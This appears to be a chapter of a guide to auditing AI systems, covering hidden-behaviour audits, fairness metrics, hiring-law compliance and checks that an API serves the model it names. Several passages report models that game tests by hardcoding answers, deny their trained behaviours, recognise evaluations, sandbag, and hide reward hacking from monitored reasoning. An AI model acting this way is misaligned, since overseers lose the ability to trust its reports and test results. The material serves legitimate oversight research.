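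People also can't repeat such a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained four copies of Llama to show each one, using a different method for each copy. Half the models learned from example conversations and half from documents describing the behaviour. All were then trained not to admit to it, some more strongly than others.

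The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten to be correct, which is fairly generous. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
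| Writing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internal activity. They worked well only when a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, success stayed at about 35%.

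Tools that read or alter internal activity helped mainly with the easier models. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. An internal tool found activity related to the format of such problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The "honesty" tool made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

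*AuditBench* tested something different from the 2025 exercise, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The benchmark's agent had no access to the training data, access that may have been decisive for the human teams. Its best "black-box" tools also need more control than an ordinary chat window offers, because the auditor has to remove the chat format or write part of the model's reply. Auditors negotiating access should ask for these functions by name, since a developer could reasonably think a standard chat account counts as full black-box access.

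The results may not carry over to stronger systems. All the main tests used versions of one model, and the investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model may also be easier to find than behaviour that arises by accident. The average success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of training to 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which type most resembles the models that auditors will face.

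### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside it. The sepsis model can't distinguish a test record from a real one, but a language model may notice that a scenario looks artificial and behave better than usual. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging models. Developers have begun to treat both behaviours as part of safety testing, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

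An auditor loses evidence when a model recognises tests and behaves well because of it. If a model does nothing harmful in 300 independent tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful behaviour is below about 1%, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. But if the model recognised 270 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 10%. To bring the limit back to 1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 tests of the same artificial kind, or 300 that the model doesn't recognise.

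Auditors can make tests more realistic by basing them on real requests, with personal details removed, and by giving the model the same tools and instructions it has in normal use. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, they can also compare its behaviour in runs where it mentions a possible test with its behaviour in the other runs. A large difference suggests that the overall result is too favourable. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

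### Training that changes what a model discloses

Written reasoning, or "chain of thought", appeals to auditors because they can read it without special tools. But training can change what a model writes without improving what it does. Google measured this effect in a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

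This was a small run and not part of any released model, so the figures don't show how much current models leave out. The cause was fairly clearly the training process's access to the reasoning. In a comparable run where that access was removed, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate.

Developers can also accidentally apply training pressure to a model's written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents at Anthropic make it harder to judge whether a model's bad behaviour was intentional. It adds that the effect may pass to later models if their initial training uses an affected model's reasoning. According to the article, Anthropic relied little on written reasoning for the claims in its own risk report. This limits the damage to those claims, but not to an outside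 auditor's work.

An auditor can't detect this kind of training from the reasoning alone, because a model that takes no shortcuts and one that has stopped mentioning them may write much the same thing. The training records can show whether any reward or penalty depended on the reasoning, both for the current model and for earlier ones whose reasoning went into its training. If any did, or if the developers can't produce the records, the auditor should count shortcuts in the finished work, for example by running programs the model wrote on test cases it hasn't seen.

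## Auditing the output

At the hospital, a patient with a sepsis score of 0.58 gets the label "medium" and a patient with 0.62 gets "high", although their scores are almost the same. An auditor of the output checks the steps between what the model calculates and what someone receives, then measures how often the results are wrong and for whom.

### From a score to a result

The simplest step is a threshold, a cut-off that turns a score into a decision. Ranking instead compares patients with each other. If the hospital can closely monitor only ten patients, it may choose the ten with the highest scores, so a patient with 0.62 gets a place on a quiet day but not on a busy one. An auditor needs every patient's score for that day to judge the decision. A filter may then remove some results, such as repeat alerts about the same patient.

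Small processing steps can also change the output. A score of 0.596 is below the hospital's cut-off of 0.60, but a program that rounds to two decimal places before applying the cut-off will label the patient "high". A text field limited to nine characters would shorten "high risk unlikely" to "high risk".

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. The hospital could therefore change its chat assistant's answers without changing the model, so the auditor should record the temperature along with the thresholds and filters.

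### Moving the threshold

A false negative is a patient with sepsis whom the system doesn't label "high", and a false positive is a patient without sepsis whom it does. The false negative rate is the share of patients with sepsis that the system misses. The false positive rate is the share of patients without sepsis that it flags. Here are invented results for 1,000 old records, 100 of them from patients with sepsis. The scores are the same in every row:

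| Threshold for "high" | Cases missed | False alarms | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 | 270 | 5% | 30% | 72.5% |
| 0.60 | 15 | 90 | 15% | 10% | 89.5% |
| 0.80 | 40 | 18 | 40% | 2% | 94.2% |

Accuracy, the share of all patients with the right label, is highest at a threshold of 0.80, even though the system misses 40 of the 100 sepsis cases there, because most patients don't have sepsis. A system that never labelled anyone "high" would be 90% accurate.

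If the hospital requires the system to catch at least 95 of the 100 cases, only the threshold of 0.40 meets this requirement. Compared with 0.60, it finds 10 more cases and causes 180 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least 18 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether it is that bad is a medical judgement that an auditor can't work out from the scores, but the auditor can check who made it and whether they wrote down their reasons.

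### Error rates and calibration by group

The auditor should calculate both error rates for each group of patients. Sample sizes can be misleading, because only patients with sepsis count towards the false negative rate. A group that makes up a tenth of the 1,000 records may include only about ten patients with sepsis, so one more missed case would raise the group's false negative rate by about 10 percentage points.

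The auditor also checks calibration, meaning whether the scores match how often sepsis occurs. Of 200 patients with scores near 0.30, about 60 should turn out to have it. If 90 do, the scores are too low. Scores can be well calibrated overall but too low for one group and too high for another.

It would be natural to ask for both: equal error rates in every group, and a label that means the same thing in every group. Unfortunately, the two generally conflict when groups have different base rates, that is, when the condition is more common in one group than in another. In this example, the system catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients in both groups:

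| | Patients over 80 | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 30% |

The error rates are identical, but "high" means a 67% chance of sepsis for one patient and a 30% chance for another. In general, if *b* is the base rate,

correct alarms / false alarms = (true positive rate / false positive rate) × *b* / (1 − *b*)

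If error rates are equal, the first factor on the right is the same for both groups, so different base rates must give different results. The only useful exception is a system with no false alarms.

A similar conflict applies to the scores themselves. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let *s*₁ be the average score of patients with sepsis and *s*₀ that of patients without it. Then

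*b* × *s*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *s*₀ = *b*

If *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the same in both groups, this can hold for two different values of *b* only if *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₀ = 0, which means the model is perfect. So an auditor who finds one of these inequalities hasn't necessarily found a fault. The hospital has to decide beforehand which one it will tolerate. For sepsis, it might care most about equal false negative rates, since a missed case can be fatal.

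### Consistency over repeated runs

The sepsis model gives the same score every time it receives the same record, but a chat assistant may answer the same question differently each time. To measure this, the auditor asks each question several times with the same settings. If the assistant recommends calling a doctor in 17 of 20 runs, two runs picked at random will match on whether to call a doctor about 73% of the time.

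Repeated runs also show whether an assistant's errors vary from run to run. One assistant might answer each of 100 questions correctly 90% of the time, while another might always get the same 90 right and the other 10 wrong. Both would score about 90 in a single run. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the first assistant's score to about 97%, if its errors are independent, but wouldn't help the second, because its answers don't change between runs.

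### The impact ratio

Auditors of hiring tools often don't know which applicants would have done the job well, so they can't calculate error rates. They can still compare selection rates using the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 30 / 50 = 0.6.

US employers usually compare this figure with the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The rule is a rule of thumb and can't prove or rule out discrimination. It can also miss large differences in rejection rates when a tool accepts most people. For example, a tool that accepts 99% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.91, although it rejects women ten times as often as men.

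### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires the best-known audit defined almost wholly by outputs. The *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains that employers may not use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) in the city unless they ensure a bias audit was done and give the required notices. The city began to enforce the law on 5 July 2023. An independent auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must have the audit repeated every year and publish a summary.

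Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes that figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. One practical reason to audit outputs is limited access to the rest of the system. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that most employers rent their tools from vendors, and that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the training data or the software behind the tool.

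An auditor of outputs has to decide which output to measure. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The choice can greatly change the result. If a tool passes 45% of women and 50% of men, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.9. If recruiters then invite 40% of those women and 60% of those men to interviews, 18% of all the women and 30% of all the men get an interview, and the ratio is 0.6.

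The choice of data also matters, because the rules let employers pool their data with data from others who use the same vendor's model. If one employer's tool selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, its ratio is 0.5. Pooling its data with data from employers whose tools select 360 of 900 women and 360 of 900 men raises the ratio to 0.95.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, half of the men and half of the women might score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1, even though everyone in the top 10% is a man. An employer who interviews only the top 10% would then interview no women. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, a company that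 performs these audits and had to use the measure they criticised.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports for 18 of the 391 employers, notices to applicants for 13, and both for 11.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. If two employers use the same model but give its score different weight, only one of them may need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't required to publish one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers who answered their questions, 23 said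 the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may look different.

The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers also left out 20% of the ratios because each was for a group that made up less than 2% of the data. The rules allow this to avoid unreliable figures, but most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

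The good results may reflect which audits employers choose to publish. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Some interviewees believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below four-fifths. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Selective publication could easily produce the good results. If half of 100 tools had a poor ratio, and employers published all 50 good audits but only one bad one, 98% of the published audits would look fine.

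Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The fine can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues can't prove that this explains their figures, but they know of one employer that published an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and later took it down.

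### Enforcement of the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible. That department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. One company may have several of these problems, and nobody has established that each one broke the law, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences of opinion about a few hard cases.

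Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the potential problems included the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the law allows the city to investigate without a complaint, although Wright and colleagues had written that it does not. If the city waits for complaints, it will probably miss most violations, because applicants rarely know that a tool has rejected them.

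*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still referred to "quiet enforcement activity" in August 2026, but that may be changing. A November note from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

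Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, so its law has the criterion that New York City's lacks. Connecticut's law, which draws on Local Law 144 and takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but not bias audits. If someone sues an employer there, the court may consider the employer's tests for bias.

### Paired tests

An impact ratio can't show why two groups have different results. The tool may treat them differently, or their applications may differ. A paired test rules out the second possibility. The auditor makes two copies of each application, changes only the name or another attribute in one of them, and compares the tool's answers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler et al., 2024) was an early application of this approach to language models. It notes that laws often require an audit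 of AI without making clear what an audit is. A paired test at least has a precise purpose, which is to check whether changing one attribute changes the tool's answer.

The following invented results come from 1,000 CVs, each with a man's name on one copy and a woman's on the other:

| Language model's recommendation | CVs |
|---|---|
| Interview both | 380 |
| Interview only the man | 60 |
| Interview only the woman | 30 |
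| Interview neither | 530 |

The model recommends 44% of the men and 41% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.93, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. With separate samples of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the margin of error on the 3-point gap would be about 4 points, so the auditor couldn't rule out chance. The paired test is more sensitive because the 910 CVs that got the same answer for both names drop out of the comparison. In 60 of the other 90, the model recommended only the version with the man's name. If the name made no difference, those 90 would split about evenly, and either side would rarely get more than 54.

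The auditor should also submit identical copies of each CV and compare the answers. A language model's answers vary, so they might differ on 70 of 1,000 CVs even when the names match. Differing answers are therefore a sign of bias only when they mostly favour one group of names.

A paired test can find only the effects of what the auditor changes. If a tool marks down applicants for career breaks, which more women than men have, both copies of a CV will contain the same break and get the same answer. The test will find nothing, even though the impact ratio may well be low. Names can also suggest class or age, so an effect of the name isn't always an effect of gender or race. The result applies only to the jobs, CVs and instructions in the test. A model that treats names equally when it grades one CV at a time may not do so when it picks three people out of fifty.

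Audits of output often focus on hiring because the law does. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) instead tests for unequal treatment across a sample of everyday activities and reports which cases people said mattered most to them. This avoids the assumption, built into rules based on ratios, that people care most about the largest gaps.

### A model's accuracy is not the system's

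Technical performance is the most common quality in the audits Davis and colleagues reviewed, appearing in 69% of the documents. Most of these evaluations measured the model, using metrics such as accuracy. But many, including the audit of melanoma classifiers, presented the result as the performance of the whole system.

The hospital could make the same mistake. The supplier's brochure correctly states that the model, with a threshold of 0.40, catches 95% of sepsis cases in testing. On the wards, 100 patients develop sepsis. The schema rejects six of their records, so the model scores 94 patients and flags 89. A filter meant to stop repeat alerts wrongly hides seven of those, so the doctors receive 82 alerts. The model still catches about 95% of the patients it scores, but the system catches only 82% of all the patients with sepsis. To find the lower figure, an auditor has to start from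 a list of everyone who had sepsis. The log of scores isn't enough, even for an auditor who has spotted the hidden alerts, because it leaves out the six patients who never got a score.

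## Auditing the interface: APIs, system prompts and screens

The interface determines what reaches the model and what a person or another program receives back. The hospital runs the sepsis model itself, but its chat assistant uses a language model on another company's servers. An auditor of the assistant therefore has to check the API that connects it to the language model, as well as the screen where doctors read the answers.

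### What one API call can hide

Suppose a doctor asks the assistant for the dose of an antibiotic. The hospital's software sends the API a request with the name of a model, the question and perhaps a few settings, and gets back some text. In between, the company that runs the model can change several things that the text doesn't reveal:

| What can change | How it happens | Possible effect at the hospital |
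|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company points the same name to a newer model | The hospital tested a version that no longer answers |
| Compression | The company stores the weights with fewer digits | Answers change slightly, usually for the worse |
| Routing | A program chooses one of many servers, or a cheaper model | Two doctors get answers of different quality |
| Filters | Another program blocks or alters text | A question about an overdose gets a refusal |
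| Default settings | The company fills in whatever the request leaves out | Answers vary more, or stop halfway |
| Added instructions | The company puts its own system prompt before the question | Answers leave out details the hospital wants |

Saving money is one reason for such changes. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, but only 70 at 8 bits. Publishing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the software around an open model can remain hidden, as Neumann and Singh point out.

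Auditors can sometimes detect added instructions from token counts. Most companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and report how many tokens each request contained. If the auditor counts 40 tokens in a request and the API reports 65, the company has probably added 25. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AgentProv* for 75 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. At 44% of the endpoints, the reported count differed from what the model's official format would produce.

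A company can also withdraw an API altogether. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial firm that lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. The auditor should switch off the API connection in a copy of the system and check what the doctor's screen shows.

### Comparing an API with the model it names

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), models could usually name their family and developer but not their size, and a system prompt could often make them claim to be a different model. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues put the same 100 questions to two open models running on their own hardware and to API services, always choosing the most likely next word. The answers never matched exactly, probably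 because of small differences in hardware and software.

Auditors therefore compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the task as a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of answers came from the same source. The auditor collects one set from a trusted copy of the model and one from the API, with the same prompts and settings, and calculates

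MMD = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the trusted copy, and *y* and *y*′ are two from the API, all to the same prompt. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a *k* that counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero when answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source.

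Suppose, for example, that the trusted copy gives the one-word answer "likely" 80% of the time and "possible" 20%, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the API match with probability 0.5, as do one from each. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

Small samples rarely give an MMD of exactly zero, even for identical models, so the auditor needs to know how large a value chance could produce. The auditor can mix all the answers, split them at random into two new sets many times, and recalculate the MMD for each split. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

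Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models whose answers they had altered by compressing the weights or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a change about three times in four. It did much worse with the mildest compression, to 16 bits. It detected replacement by a different model every time, except between some members of the same family, where it succeeded about three times in four.

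They then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version, since providers commonly use either. Eleven failed, far more than would be expected by chance. Each test cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

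A failed test shows that the answers differ but doesn't explain why. Answers from one of Perplexity's endpoints differed from those of the Llama model Perplexity named about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity might have replaced the model, but the endpoint's answers also varied less than they should have, which could happen with the right model if it ran at a lower temperature than the auditors had requested.

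### Partial substitution and false accusations

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by replacing only some of the answers. If a share ρ comes from a cheaper model, the difference in each answer's probability is multiplied by ρ, and the MMD, which depends on squared differences, is multiplied by ρ². With 20% of answers replaced, the 0.18 from the earlier example falls to 0.18 × 0.04 = 0.0072. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the test did no better than chance when 20% of a model's answers came from a compressed copy. They add that a provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and use the real model only for those.

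The test can also wrongly flag honest providers. Wang and colleagues ran five unchanged open models with each of three system prompts: a single space, a short sentence, and about 50 tokens of customer service instructions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly detected a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, including 3 of the 5 where the prompt was only a space. A newer test, based on how highly the trusted model ranks each token, was wrong in 8 of the 15.

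Whether these alarms were errors depends on what the auditor wants to know. They were false accusations for someone who suspects fraud, but a hospital that tested its assistant without the added instructions may well want the alarm, because its doctors are now getting different answers.

Wang and colleagues' own method offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars with different names, and counts how often the model chooses each one, ignoring the wording of its answers. With 1,000 requests per endpoint, the method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and wrongly flagged only 1 of the 15 unchanged ones. On nine commercial endpoints, it raised two alarms and the older test raised eight, but nobody outside the providers knows which alarms were right.

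*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with partial substitution by looking for individual odd answers instead of a change in the average. The auditor runs the named model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer from the API:

z = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

For each token, *s* is the surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* is the average surprise under the model's probabilities, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. If an honest provider uses an unusual temperature, all the scores shift together. The auditor removes this shift by recalculating the scores at whichever temperature brings their sum closest to zero. Answers that still score above 3 are suspicious, and the auditor raises an alarm if there are more of them than an honest provider's settings would produce.

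The method wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When about 20 of 200 requests went to a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous version of the same model on its developer's own platform, and the method never detected it, even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so the method can't check closed models such as GPT or Claude. For those, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) compares a reseller's answers with answers from the official API, using five prompts and 250 requests.

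### Resellers of closed models

Resellers have a particularly strong motive to cheat, because the official models are expensive and customers have few ways to check what they receive. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which sell access to models in regions where the developers don't offer it. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, so some published results may come from a different model than the one the paper names.

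They tested eight models through three of the services, 24 endpoints in all. A fingerprinting program, which guesses the model from its answers to set questions, matched 11 endpoints to a different model from the one advertised. Some of these matches looked like fraud, such as a small open model in place of GPT-5. However, four of the 11 were to a larger or newer model from the same family, which a seller trying to save money would hardly choose, so those may be the program's mistakes. In a trial with known models, 4% of its decisions were wrong.

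The largest loss of quality came from endpoints that passed the identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet the program identified the model at all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. A hospital that checked only which model was answering would have missed a drop of more than 46 points, so an auditor should also test the quality of the answers.

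A substitute can also score about as well as the real model on some tests. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o mini at one reseller, scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the real model's 44.6%, so an auditor who used only those questions would have found nothing wrong. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and the real model scored 14.4%.

Special hardware could give stronger evidence, because some chips can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of which software and weights that area contains. Cai and colleagues measured a 3% loss of speed when such a chip handled 64 requests at once, and 15% with one request at a time. The provider has to agree to use the hardware, and the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

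### When the right model gives worse answers

Answers can also get worse when the provider is honest and the model hasn't changed. In August 2025, users complained about the quality of Claude, and in September Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in its serving stack, the software and hardware that run a finished model and return its replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives these details:

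| Fault | Began | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | 5 August | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts |
| Wrong setting on one type of chip | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for the chip | 25 August | The system sometimes dropped the most probable next token |

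The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour two days later. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Messages in the same conversation tended to go to the same server, so some people repeatedly got bad answers while others noticed nothing.

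The share of misrouted requests also depended on where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An auditor who tested the same model through Google would have had almost no chance of finding the fault.

In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for what seemed to be a different problem, and it happened to hide the compiler fault. When they rewrote the code in August 2025 and removed the workaround, the fault began to affect answers.

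Anthropic explains that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A benchmark could have revealed little at first. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, the expected score drops to 79.4%, which is within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system, where the tests will go through the same routing as customers' requests.

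### The same model inside another product

In the spring of 2026, the API worked properly but the product built on it did not. According to Fortune (2026), some Claude Code users cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

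- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the screen seem frozen. It told users and let them change the setting, but most kept the default. It reversed the decision on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began to delete the model's old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. The software was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it do so at every later step, so the model kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
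- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of messages. Anthropic removed it four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

The third change is the easiest to underestimate. Engineers had tested it for several weeks and seen no decline. They found the drop only when they used a broader set of tests and removed lines of the system prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. Auditors can do the same if they can edit the prompt. Checking how lines interact takes many more tests, because a prompt of 20 lines contains 190 pairs.

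Code reviews and automated tests missed the deletion bug partly because it appeared only in conversations that had been idle for an hour, which test scripts rarely imitate. Staff were also using different versions of the tool from customers. Neither an outside auditor testing Claude through the API that March nor a perfect model-identity test would have found a problem.

### Instructions the user never sees

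The placement of an instruction can matter as well as its content. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial language models information about 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The position alone changed how the models described people and what they decided about them. An auditor who pastes the hospital's instructions into an ordinary chat window is therefore not testing the hospital's assistant, even if the wording is identical.

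In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, published antisemitic posts, some of which praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot and said the underlying language model was not the cause. The update had restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering and one not to fear offending "politically correct" people. Grok's answers to extremist posts tended to be extremist too.

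This account comes from the company itself, which blames only the instructions. But a model arguably shouldn't praise Hitler merely because someone tells it to match a tone. To judge how much the prompt was to blame, an auditor could give the same instructions and posts to several models. If only Grok's model produced such answers, the fault would be at least partly in the model.

The auditor needs the full text that reached the model, including anything that software added from the user's history or other people's posts. The auditor also needs a dated record of every change to that text, because a bad answer may have come from an earlier version of the system prompt.

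### The same document in another format

People often give a system a file instead of typing, and a program then has to extract the text. If a referral letter has two columns and the program reads straight across the page, it may attach the word "no" to the wrong symptom, and the model will then receive different information from what the doctor sees in the letter.

*Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products that estimate job applicants' personalities. The researchers submitted different versions of the same applicant's material and compared the scores. Crystal often gave the same CV different scores as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI repeatedly linked material to stored profiles, often the wrong ones. The researchers concluded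 that neither product was a valid personality test.

This is a kind of stress test, and it works even if the auditor doesn't know anyone's true personality, because a large change in the score means at least one of the scores is wrong. A stable score can still be wrong, because a product that called everybody an extrovert would pass. As with paired tests, the auditor should also submit identical copies.

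### Does an API test show what users see?

Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how AI products answer voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the test covered 151,872 answers from seven products and found significant gaps between English and Spanish answers. According to NPR's report on the test, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), 14% of the October answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

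Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The testers replied that they got comparable results on the web.

The objection is reasonable in principle, because voters mostly use the consumer product, where a company may add election safeguards that a plain API call doesn't trigger. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app, Claude.ai, were specifically about elections or voting. But if the web results really were comparable, the developer interface can't explain most of Claude's errors.

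The reply is stronger evidence if the comparison used many questions. If Claude got 33% of answers wrong through the API and 23% on the web, with 100 questions on each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points, so the two results could easily look "comparable". With 1,000 questions on each, the margin would be about 4 points. The best design would be a paired test that puts the same questions to both interfaces on the same day, in new accounts with no history.

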